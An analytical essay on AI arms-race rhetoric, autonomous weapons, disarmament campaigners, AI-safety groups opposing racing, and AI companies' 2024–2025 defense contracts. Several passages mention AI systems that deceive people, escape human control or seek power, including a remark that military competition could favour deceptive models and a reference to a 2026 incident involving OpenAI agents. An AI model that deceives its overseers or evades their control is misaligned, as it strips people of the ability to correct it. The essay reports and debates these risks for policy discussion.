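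Ray Acheson and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) judge security by what happens to people, including people in the rival country, so they don't consider someone living under a drone any safer because a democracy owns it. Their analysis is also feminist. Acheson connects autonomous weapons with a culture that treats domination as strength and associates both with masculinity. In that culture, a government that accepts limits looks weak, even if they would make its own citizens safer.

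Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and AI Now's chief AI scientist, makes a related argument from the history of nuclear power. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) draws on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr distinguished *individual risk*, the chance that a particular person dies in a given year, from *societal risk*, the chance of an event that kills many people. He thought democracies weigh both, while armies and autocracies give too much weight to societal risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the supposed arms race pushes American policy the same way. If losing to China would be a national disaster, a few hundred deaths from faulty software may seem acceptable.

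Hawks can answer that one country's strength sometimes protects others. Ukrainians are safer because their allies make good air defenses, and Taiwan might be safer if China expected to lose a war. This is a good answer when hawks can say who is protected and from what, but it doesn't support the general claim that American dominance in AI makes the world safe.

### Military AI as destiny

The Yale scholar also objects that the 2022 chip controls, which officials justified partly by the danger of Chinese AI weapons, treated military AI as inevitable. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan calls national security "another trump card against democratic deliberation", because appeals to it make racing look patriotic and restraint look reckless.

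Acheson rejects that premise and so demands that states prohibit all military use of AI. If militarism and profit drive the arms race, governments could stop it by changing what they buy and whom they pay. States have refused a promising weapon before, as when they banned blinding lasers in 1995.

But some of the pressure comes from battlefield conditions, such as the jamming of drones in Ukraine, and talk has little effect on those. The objection is more persuasive for the contest over AGI, where governments are responding largely to each other's statements and plans.

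### The people already harmed

On 6 July 2026, Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia with drones that their operators could not control after launch. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that the drones' software had learned to recognize fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near people running for shelter, killing 19-year-old Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Moffett calls this the first reported case of autonomous weapons being used against civilians, although the civilians were not the target.

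In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that policymakers neglect such harms because they concentrate on hypothetical ones. Their example is President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Its reporting rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, partly out of fear that such models could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. Almost no model was that large, so the rule did not cover the AI that armies were already using to find targets. This is good evidence that fear of catastrophe can crowd out other concerns, but it is less relevant to race talk.

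Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, made with AI Now, uses a fictional case to show how targeting software can go wrong. A *kill chain* is the military sequence of finding, identifying, tracking, choosing, attacking and assessing a target. In the case, a man's phone enters an area that an army is watching. Software translates one of his texts as "launching soon". Another program scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, and an analyst has three minutes to check the evidence. A drone's software then labels four people loading trucks as "military-aged males" because of their size and the way they walk.

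Small errors add up in such a chain. If five automated judgments were each right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all five would be right only 59 percent of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>). The errors probably wouldn't be independent, since an analyst who has just seen a score of seven may read an ambiguous post as support for the enemy. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

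The label "military-aged males" also treats being a man as evidence of being a fighter. WILPF objected to the same assumption by Israeli analysts, who reportedly checked only whether a target's name was male. The political scientist Lene Hansen has criticized securitization theory itself on related grounds, arguing that its focus on what powerful people say can lead it to overlook people whose insecurity nobody in power mentions.

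### Can commercial models be reliable enough?

Khlaaf's main concern is reliability. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than certifying a "vehicle" for every purpose. Khlaaf and Myers West say military AI needs the same treatment, with a defined task and an acceptable failure rate. AI companies instead offer general test scores and "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful answers.

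An army that says only that its AI is "safe" doesn't specify how often it may fail. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a standard engineering scale of safety levels. At the lowest level, a safety system may fail in 1 to 10 percent of the cases where someone needs it, and at the highest, in 0.001 to 0.01 percent. If a check against wrongful strikes were needed 13,000 times, the number of targets in the American campaign against Iran, it would fail between 130 and 1,300 times at the lowest level and about once at most at the highest.

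Commercial models bring further problems because they learn from data that an enemy may be able to tamper with, and they may contain personal information that helps an army track people. *Mind the Gap* therefore suggests keeping military systems separate from commercial models. It concedes that the Israeli targeting systems Lavender and Gospel were not commercial models, so the deaths in Gaza are evidence about AI targeting in general rather than about commercial models in particular. The American military has since used Anthropic's Claude in Maven, its targeting system. Claude is far more capable than the models of 2024, which weakens broad claims that such systems perform badly, but failure rates for particular military tasks are still unknown.

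Khlaaf and Myers West's refusal to use human performance as the standard is harder to defend, because human analysts also make mistakes and an army could reasonably ask whether the software errs less often. But the army should compare the total number of mistakes as well as the rate. Analysts who choose 100 targets and get 5 percent wrong make 5 mistakes, but if software lets them choose 1,000 and get only 3 percent wrong, they make 30.

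A reliable enough system would meet this criticism, but it wouldn't satisfy Acheson, who would ban military AI that worked perfectly.

### From safety to security

At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The same week, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June, the United States turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

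The British institute said it would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and it set up a team with the interior ministry to work on criminal misuse of AI. It kept testing advanced models for dangerous abilities and in July 2025 launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, so its work on loss of control continued after the name change.

The American institute changed more. It was to focus on foreign AI and on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Action Plan directed it to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and directed its parent agency to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the agency's guidance on AI risk.

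In Starr's terms, both governments moved away from work on some harms to individuals but kept working on disasters. The AI safety community, which worries mostly about disasters, lost less from this change than people who study discrimination. AI Now had little trust in the old institutes either, because companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI had helped set their testing standards.

### How good are the replies?

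Safety advocates who use the language of security say that it reaches officials who ignore other arguments. The Action Plan supports this claim. It favors fewer rules, yet it orders research on why AI systems behave as they do and how to control them, because unpredictable AI is hard to use in defense, where lives are at stake (AGORA's copy, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). Even some critics argue this way. Abiri defends regulation as good for national security, and Khlaaf and Myers West warn that careless use of AI could weaken America against China.

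The reply holds for research and testing, though the research may make weapons more dependable. Appeals to national security have done less to win binding rules. In 2023 Amodei warned the Senate of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI, but in the same testimony he argued that pausing would hand power to America's adversaries. Opponents of regulation can easily use that argument against the rules his warning was meant to support.

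Another reply is that states face real threats. This rebuts anyone who thinks the danger exists only in speeches, since Russia does attack Ukrainian cities such as Zaporizhzhia. Some scholars also criticize securitization theory for its suspicion of emergencies, because a crisis such as climate change may deserve exceptional measures. But a real threat justifies only measures that address it. For example, Russian drone attacks are a reason to send Ukraine air defenses, but they do little to justify exempting an American chatbot company from safety tests.

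Safety advocates also say that refusing to engage leaves the work to others. This argument is most convincing for people who can change decisions, such as the officials behind the chip controls when they worked in the White House. It is less convincing for a company that sells AI to an army, because every supplier can say that a worse one would take its place, and the army gets the system either way. Advocates who make this argument also underrate what outsiders can do. Campaigners against landmines had no say over the great powers' arsenals, but they helped persuade most of the world's governments to give up the weapon.

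## Who in AI safety opposes racing, and how close are they to disarmament advocates?

Some people who fear superintelligence agree with the anti-militarists that racing is dangerous. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has campaigned for years against both autonomous weapons and a race to superintelligence. Most other safety groups that oppose racing want limits on the most powerful AI, and those limits would not cover most autonomous weapons. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies also called for slower progress. But Amodei, who has explained the idea in the most detail, would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

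### The 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter on autonomous weapons on 28 July 2015, at an international conference of AI researchers. Stuart Russell had the idea for the letter, according to GBH (2015), and the signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and researchers at Google and Facebook. They asked governments to prevent a military AI arms race through "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". FLI (2015) counted 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers. By January 2016 more than 3,000 researchers had signed, according to Stop Killer Robots.

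The researchers were partly defending their own profession, whereas a landmine campaigner would have started with the harm to victims. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who supported bans on chemical and biological weapons, and to the physicists who supported treaties against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. They also worried that AI weapons would turn the public against AI.

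The rule they proposed was close to what the treaty campaign wanted and used its phrase, "meaningful human control". It did not cover drones whose pilots choose every target, and because it was limited to "offensive" weapons, it would also exempt the automatic guns that protect warships. A researcher could therefore sign the letter and still work for an army.

The signatories thought an arms race would be almost inevitable once any major power went ahead with these weapons, because they need no rare materials and would soon be cheap. The United States and China have since gone ahead, so a treaty can now only limit the race.

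FLI stayed involved. In 2017 it worked with Russell on *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of tiny killer drones, which the treaty campaign showed to diplomats in Geneva. In September 2026 it cosponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the ICRC and The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Ministers and UN officials there called on states to begin negotiating a treaty at the CCW conference in November, but the states did not do so.

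The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also organized the March 2023 letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Its chair, Max Tegmark, connects the two causes in *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), which applies the campaign's phrase to all AI systems, not just weapons.

### Arguments against racing

In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the dangers of a race from the dangers of talking about one. A real race could make conflict more likely and lead developers to cut corners on safety. Talk of a race could have the same effects before anyone was racing, if companies and governments acted on it. They discussed what AI researchers could do about this and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. Theirs is the safety argument against racing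 that comes closest to the anti-militarists' objections to race talk, and Ó hÉigeartaigh later developed it in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

Tegmark replied to Amodei's entente strategy in October 2024. He argued that in an arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but in what he called a "suicide race" both lose if either one finishes. He considered the race to AGI a suicide race because he expected companies to build AGI before anyone knew how to control it. He wanted the United States and China each to impose safety standards on its own companies. These standards would still allow "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular purposes.

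If Tegmark is right, a government can decide not to build AGI without trusting its rival, because it would gain nothing by building AGI first. This avoids the prisoner's dilemma only for a government that thinks loss of control is close to certain, since one that puts the risk at 10 percent may still want to build AGI first.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* makes a weaker claim that more officials could accept. They argue that supporters of racing underestimate its risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives. These arguments concern the racing country's own interests, whereas a disarmament campaigner would ask first about the people the race might harm, wherever they live.

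Rendall and colleagues warn that a race has three dangers: being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control of AI.

The least persuasive argument against racing is that the United States might lose. It could also fall behind by not racing, which hawks cite as a reason to go faster. The argument works only if American racing would push China into a race it would otherwise avoid. Rendall and colleagues think this is likely because they doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now.

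Rendall and colleagues' argument about war overlaps with the case against autonomous weapons, because both concern machines that leave people too little time to decide. A nuclear power that was falling behind might hand launch decisions to AI. The Soviet Union set a precedent with "dead hand", a partly automatic system for retaliating if an attack killed its leaders. A race would also make control of Taiwan and its chip factories more important. But Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a government would start a war to stop a rival's AI program. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack and less careful about losing control of it.

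Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race would leave less time to prevent this and make both governments more secretive. Rendall and colleagues also quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

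A short calculation with the payoffs from *Racing to the Precipice* (0 for a disaster, 1 − *e* for a rival's success) shows how officials could reach that point. Suppose a government has two options:

- It can let its rival build superintelligence alone, with a 10 percent chance of disaster. This is worth 0.9(1 − *e*).
- It can race, with an even chance of winning and a chance *q* of disaster. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *e*, so racing is worth (1 − *q*)(1 − *e*/2).

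Setting the two equal gives the highest risk the government would accept in order to race.

| Enmity (*e*) | Value of letting the rival build it | Highest risk accepted in a race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 70% |

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that proving AI is dangerous may not be enough to stop a race. A government that sees its rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction would take an enormous risk to prevent it. In this model, talking about a race does harm if it makes the rivals more hostile to each other.

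Rendall and colleagues also mention the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when many people can each take a dangerous step alone, the least cautious one decides for everybody. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. If each independently had a 1 percent chance of releasing an unsafe system, the chance that at least one would do so is about 52 percent (1 − 0.99<sup>72</sup>). Most of those projects lack the chips to build superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to make it possible on ordinary hardware eventually.

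For that reason they doubt that a ban could last. They put more hope in joint research on alignment, and in countries freely sharing whatever they discover. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization, because neither side wanted the other's weapons to go off by mistake. This is a sensible precedent for alignment, but it is far from disarmament, because it made arsenals safer without making them smaller.

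### Groups that want a halt or a long delay

PauseAI wants a pause "enforced by a treaty", according to the FAQ that Astral Codex Ten quotes. ControlAI lobbies lawmakers and wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, helped write a 2024 plan that would prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, goes furthest in opposing an AI race. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, call for a worldwide halt. States would put large collections of chips under international monitoring and outlaw research that makes AI more capable. If a country kept running a forbidden data center and diplomacy failed, the others would have to be willing to destroy it.

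In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The group's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough for the world to prepare.

These plans would have little direct effect on autonomous weapons, since small drones don't need large training runs or large collections of chips. Likewise, the treaty Stop Killer Robots wants would not stop a company from training a superintelligent chatbot.

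### The companies ask to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and notes that the statement did not yet ask anyone to change pace.

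Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for one directly on 12 September, a few days after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the company and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Altman and Musk soon said they agreed with Amodei.

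In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei explains why he had opposed a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers would have learned little from extra time with them. He thinks they could learn a great deal from today's models. He was also alarmed that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

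1. Each company admits outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the second step, any slowdown among American companies, should be "limited by the lead" they have over authoritarian regimes. If the companies slowed down by more than that, Amodei argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects might lose control of their AI, or keep control and use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies.

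This limit makes the plan hard to carry out. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two for safety work, but *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American lead in AI research at a few months. If the lead is six months, and American companies work at half speed for a year while Chinese companies carry on as before, the Americans make six months of progress and the Chinese make twelve. The lead is then gone, and the Americans have gained only six months. A longer delay would need a larger lead or an agreement with China.

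Parrack, who writes for the research group Forethought, thinks the United States can spare more computing power for work such as safety because it has about nine times as much for AI as China. One leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that research speed rises with roughly the square root of computing power, so the American lab would advance about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good AI. It could then match its competitor's pace with 29 percent of its computing power. If it used twice as much as the Chinese lab, it would advance about 1.4 times as fast and still have 43 percent left for other work, including safety.

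The estimate depends on China neither obtaining many more chips nor combining its existing ones in one project. Parrack also argues that slowing down would give companies time to protect their models from theft.

Amodei supports both a slowdown and a U.S. lead. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that fearing a race and supporting chip controls "aren't really opposed", because he was worried about a contest between equals. In his September essay he asks Washington not to sell China advanced chips or chipmaking machines, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centers abroad. In his November essay he supports the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long worried about AI catastrophe, agrees with him that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable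 precautions.

Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry replied to the September plan with hostility rather than treating it as an offer of cooperation. That is a problem for the third step, since Amodei needs China's help to make a slowdown last longer than the American lead.

American critics made different complaints. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need strong defenses but asks what it means to lead in AI. Turning a better model into a fleet of drones takes minerals, factories and trained engineers, and China may be ahead in some of those. Bauschard also says that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes it would obey Beijing. This is not quite fair, because Amodei considers both possibilities. Shultz makes the better point that Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese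 developers care less about losing control. The worst known incident of 2026 involved agents from OpenAI, an American company.

In November, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reports that Amodei would support a verifiable global freeze that included China. PauseAI mainly asks for the same thing, so they disagree largely about whether it can happen. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Anthropic's requirements that several leading labs in several countries stop under the same conditions and that each be able to check on the others. PauseAI campaigns for this, while Amodei plans for the likelihood that nobody will achieve it soon.

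### How far they agree with disarmament advocates

| | What it would limit | Who must accept the limit | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Superintelligence and autonomous weapons | All states | Prohibit fully autonomous ones everywhere |
| MIRI | Training and research that lead toward superintelligence | Every state, under threat of force | Mostly unaffected |
| Rendall and colleagues | Racing, more than AI itself | Either country can start alone by sharing safety research | Concerned mainly about AI in nuclear decisions |
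| Amodei | The speed of AI progress | Democracies first, then China if possible | Legitimate uses, with strict oversight |
| Stop Killer Robots | Autonomous weapons | All states | Prohibit some and regulate the rest |

Like Stop Killer Robots, FLI and the groups that seek a halt want binding rules for the United States as well as China, and think governments can choose not to race. Amodei shares these views only in part, because he expects the race to continue unless China agrees to a deal that he considers very hard to verify.

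Disarmament advocates and the AI safety advocates who oppose racing disagree about which harm matters most, so they need different kinds of treaty. If ten countries use a weapon equally and nine give it up, nine-tenths of the harm disappears, so a landmine treaty was worth having without the great powers. But if ten countries could build a superintelligence that nobody can control and nine promise not to, the tenth could still build one that kills everyone, although it may take longer. Campaigners for a weapons treaty can therefore start with willing governments and hope that stigma restrains the others, while campaigners for a halt need the United States and China from the beginning.

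Some AI safety opponents of racing accept the use of force. Yudkowsky and Soares think a single forbidden project could end humanity, so they want a threat strong enough to stop it. The landmine convention, by contrast, relies on reports, meetings and requests for explanation, and no member may bomb another for keeping mines. Yudkowsky and Soares would tell an anti-militarist that clear rules make an attack less likely, because every government would know in advance what was forbidden. Their approach is more orderly than the deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where each state decides for itself when to sabotage a rival.

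An equal rule would also have to apply to the United States. If an American company broke the treaty and Washington protected it, China would be entitled to attack a data center in Virginia. Few American politicians would sign such a treaty. If they insisted on an American exception, non-aligned states could make the same complaint about the treaty that they make about nuclear weapons. WILPF, which opposes all war, could not support enforcement by bombing in either case. Campaign members that accept some uses of force, such as PAX, might still object that attacking a nuclear power could start the war the treaty was meant to prevent.

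They also disagree about military AI that keeps a person in charge. The 2015 signatories did not rule it out, and Amodei supports much of it. Rendall and colleagues think advanced AI might help monitor arms control agreements and make fewer emotional mistakes than people do in a crisis. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI could welcome software that helps an officer choose targets, as long as the officer can overrule it. Acheson would prohibit that software too, because an officer who stays in control can still use it to kill more people.

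## How did each side react when AI companies turned to defense work in 2024 and 2025?

Between January 2024 and July 2025, most leading American AI companies loosened their limits on military work, and four won Pentagon contracts. They mainly sold software that helps people analyze information and make decisions, a kind that Acheson would prohibit. Human rights and disarmament groups condemned the change. The AI safety community was divided, partly because one of the suppliers was Anthropic, whose founders had worried about AI catastrophe from the start.

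### From prohibitions to contracts

| Date | Step | Rule before | Rule after | Rivalry in the company's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI rewrites its usage policy | No weapons development and no "military and warfare" | No developing or using weapons; other military work possible | None |
| June 2024 | Anthropic makes exceptions for some agencies | General usage policy | Foreign intelligence analysis allowed; weapons still off limits | None |
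| November 2024 | Meta offers its Llama models to defense agencies | No military use | National security use by American agencies and contractors | China named |
| November 2024 | Anthropic joins Palantir and Amazon | June exceptions | No announced change, but Claude is available on classified systems | None |
| December 2024 | OpenAI joins Anduril | No harming people, destroying property or developing weapons | No announced change, but OpenAI works on defenses against drones | China named |
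| February 2025 | Google replaces its AI principles | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | No list of forbidden uses; Google weighs benefits against risks | "Global competition"; democracies should lead |
| June and July 2025 | The Pentagon signs contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Each company's own policy | OpenAI and Anthropic say their usage policies still apply | Anthropic wants democracies to keep the technological lead |

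OpenAI's stated reasons changed along with its rules on military use. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the company first said it had written the new policy to be clearer and easier to remember. A spokesperson later added that OpenAI wanted to allow some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools it was planning with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In October, on the day the Biden White House issued a memorandum on AI and national security, OpenAI (2024) wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that the technology could help them deter adversaries.

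In December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American maker of drones and other weapons. They planned to use OpenAI's models to help American and allied forces detect, assess and respond to attacks from the air. OpenAI had cited readability eleven months earlier, but Anduril and OpenAI's *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024) justified the work by citing an "accelerating race" with China. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Anduril's shorter version on X, "America needs to win."

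The Anduril deal is hard to reconcile with the rule against destroying property that OpenAI had published in October, because shooting down a drone destroys property. The companies also listed crewed aircraft among the threats that forces face, though they said the work would focus on drones. OpenAI could fairly reply that the rule isn't meant to leave soldiers undefended. But that would make self-defense an unwritten exception, and outsiders couldn't tell what it covered.

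Meta used competition with China to make its case. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, argued that the world would settle on one standard for open models and that China was investing heavily to make that standard Chinese. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, described contractors using Llama to summarize aircraft maintenance documents, plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Gizmodo's *Meta wants you to know it really loves America* called the decision to allow these uses a shift away from Meta's own acceptable use policy.

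That policy had been an odd restraint, because anyone who downloads Llama can do almost anything with it. It could keep out American agencies, which generally follow license terms, but not China's military, whose use of Llama was in the news at the time. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025), Meta extended access to allied governments and described wearable devices it was developing with Anduril to improve soldiers' perception and decisions.

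Anthropic moved more cautiously. *Expanding access to Claude for government* explained that selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, including early warnings of military activity, which might leave time for diplomacy. Anthropic kept its bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations. Five months later, Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude was available on Palantir's classified platform, where it would speed up analysis of large amounts of data while officials kept their authority to make decisions.

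Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, illustrated the benefit of AI with an insurance company that had cut underwriting from two weeks to three hours, and promised the government "this same asymmetric AI advantage". Faster decisions mostly save an insurer money, but critics worry that faster military decisions may leave too little time for someone to notice a mistake.

Google had the most to explain, because its pledge came out of a revolt by its own staff. Thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, for which Google had developed AI to analyze drone footage, and dozens resigned (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). The company then promised in its *AI Principles* not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. This never excluded all military work, since logistics or cybersecurity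 software doesn't have that purpose. Dropping the promise gave Google room to work on weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Google said in *Responsible AI* that it would instead assess whether benefits "substantially outweigh" risks and would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

### What the Pentagon bought

The Pentagon and OpenAI described their contract differently. OpenAI (2025) wrote about improving health care for service members, making purchasing data easier to use and defending networks. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025) quoted the Pentagon's notice, which covers prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Both descriptions could be accurate if the pilot began with paperwork, but the notice is the better guide to what the contract allowed. Breaking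 Defense (2025) reported that Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, welcomed the contract, and that the company said its restrictions on weapons still applied.

In July, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI to develop AI agents for a range of missions, including warfighting and intelligence. The Pentagon paid OpenAI only $2 million up front. At first, the contracts may have mattered more to the companies for the access they brought than for the money.

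### The critics' case

The human rights groups mainly complained that a company can cancel its own promises. Human Rights Watch said in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) that Google's reversal showed why voluntary guidelines can't replace enforceable law. Its researcher Anna Bacciarelli objected in the BBC's *Concern over Google ending ban on AI weapons* that a global leader had abandoned limits it had set for itself.

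Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty wrote in Amnesty International USA's *Global* (2025) that Google could now sell products for mass surveillance, software that generates targets faster, and drones for semi-automated "signature strikes", which are attacks on people whose behavior fits a pattern, even if nobody knows who they are. He asked Google to restore its prohibition and governments to adopt binding rules, so that companies could not hide behind a "facade of self-regulation".

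Stop Killer Robots also wanted legal regulation, and offered to support tech workers who resisted defense work. It said that in 2024 Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all withdrawn policies similar to Google's. This claim is too broad, since Anthropic made exceptions for intelligence work but kept its ban on weapons, and OpenAI also kept a rule against weapons. But the campaign was right that all three had allowed more military or intelligence use.

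The effect of a rule against weapons work depends on what counts as a weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology and a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told The Intercept that it would be "disingenuous" to help build a warfighting system while claiming to have nothing to do with weapons. Suchman considers command and control to be part of the weapon. On that view, a model that helps an officer choose targets is involved in the attack, even if other software guides the missile.

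This is also a problem for the campaigners, because the treaty they were seeking would not restrict most of these products, which count as decision support. An anti-drone system that fired on its own might count as an autonomous weapon, but the treaty would probably regulate it rather than prohibit it, as long as it attacked machines and people had adequate control over it.

In Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, explained that the campaign would now also address AI targeting and decision support, though a treaty on autonomous weapons remained its main aim. She describes a "pipeline of harm" that starts when someone collects personal data without consent and ends when an algorithm uses it to target people. The campaign also began to put pressure on those who finance the technology, launching a statement with the fund manager Etica Funds that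 asks investors to support a treaty.

### Employees

Google's workers had shown in 2018 that they could change their employer's policy. Peter Asaro, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, had helped write a letter from academics supporting the workers. He called Google's resulting pledge on weapons "really strong", according to Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles*. He thought the promise on surveillance was weaker because it depended on "norms" that differ between countries.

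Some OpenAI employees were uneasy about the Anduril partnership, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI* (2024). No protest on the scale of the Google revolt became public at OpenAI that year, but that doesn't show that most of its staff agreed with the deal. Some may have accepted a system that shoots down drones more readily than one that helps find people to bomb, and others may have doubted that a protest would work.

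Human Rights Watch isn't sure how closely Google followed its old principles, but notes that employees could at least cite them when they objected to a project. Without them, employees have to persuade managers that a project's benefits don't outweigh its risks, which is harder than pointing to a broken promise.

### Why safety advocates divided

The case for selling to the military is that armed forces will use AI whatever one company does, so it is better if they get it from a company that tests its models well, limits what customers may do with them and tells officials about the dangers. In July 2025, Anthropic wrote that its safety testing and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited" to sensitive national security work. It also planned to help defense experts anticipate hostile uses of AI. OpenAI said it wanted to help set the norms for using AI in national security.

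Maven is the best evidence for the argument. Stop Killer Robots says the 2018 protest helped end the project, but only Google's involvement ended. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and in July 2025 the CDAO listed the Maven Smart System among the platforms through which it was giving staff access to generative AI.

A supplier's refusal or conditions can still matter if the supplier is hard to replace. With four companies under contract, though, the Pentagon could give a task, such as helping to choose targets, to any company that allowed it, even if the other three refused. The most permissive company would therefore set the effective limit, unless its model was too poor for the job. Anthropic did have an advantage for a time because its models were the first from a leading AI company on the government's classified networks, as Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Statement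 from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*.

A careful supplier also has to know what its customer is doing. Anthropic could write limits into a contract, but Claude was running inside another company's software on a classified system. Outsiders could not check whether anyone respected the limits, and Anthropic itself may have had difficulty checking.

Customers also influence their suppliers. In October 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Anthropic planned to let customers such as the Defense Department use Claude to conduct cyber operations, with a person involved. Until then they had used it for tasks such as analyzing cyber threats. The source told Axios that better and more reliable models had made wider use safe. That is a reasonable ground for changing a rule, but a company that was slowly giving in to an important customer would probably say the same.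 It is hard to tell which is happening until the company refuses something the customer badly wants.

Safety advocates who oppose racing had a more basic objection: if a lead over China mostly gives American companies a reason to go faster, helping the military in the name of that lead makes loss of control more likely. Military competition could also favor models that can deceive and outwit opponents, two of the abilities alignment researchers most fear. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may also find it harder to support a slowdown that officials dislike.

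Tegmark had argued along these lines against Amodei's entente proposal two months before the Anduril deal. His argument applies more to the race described in the companies' press release than to their product, because he accepts "tool AI", and a system that only spots incoming drones might qualify.

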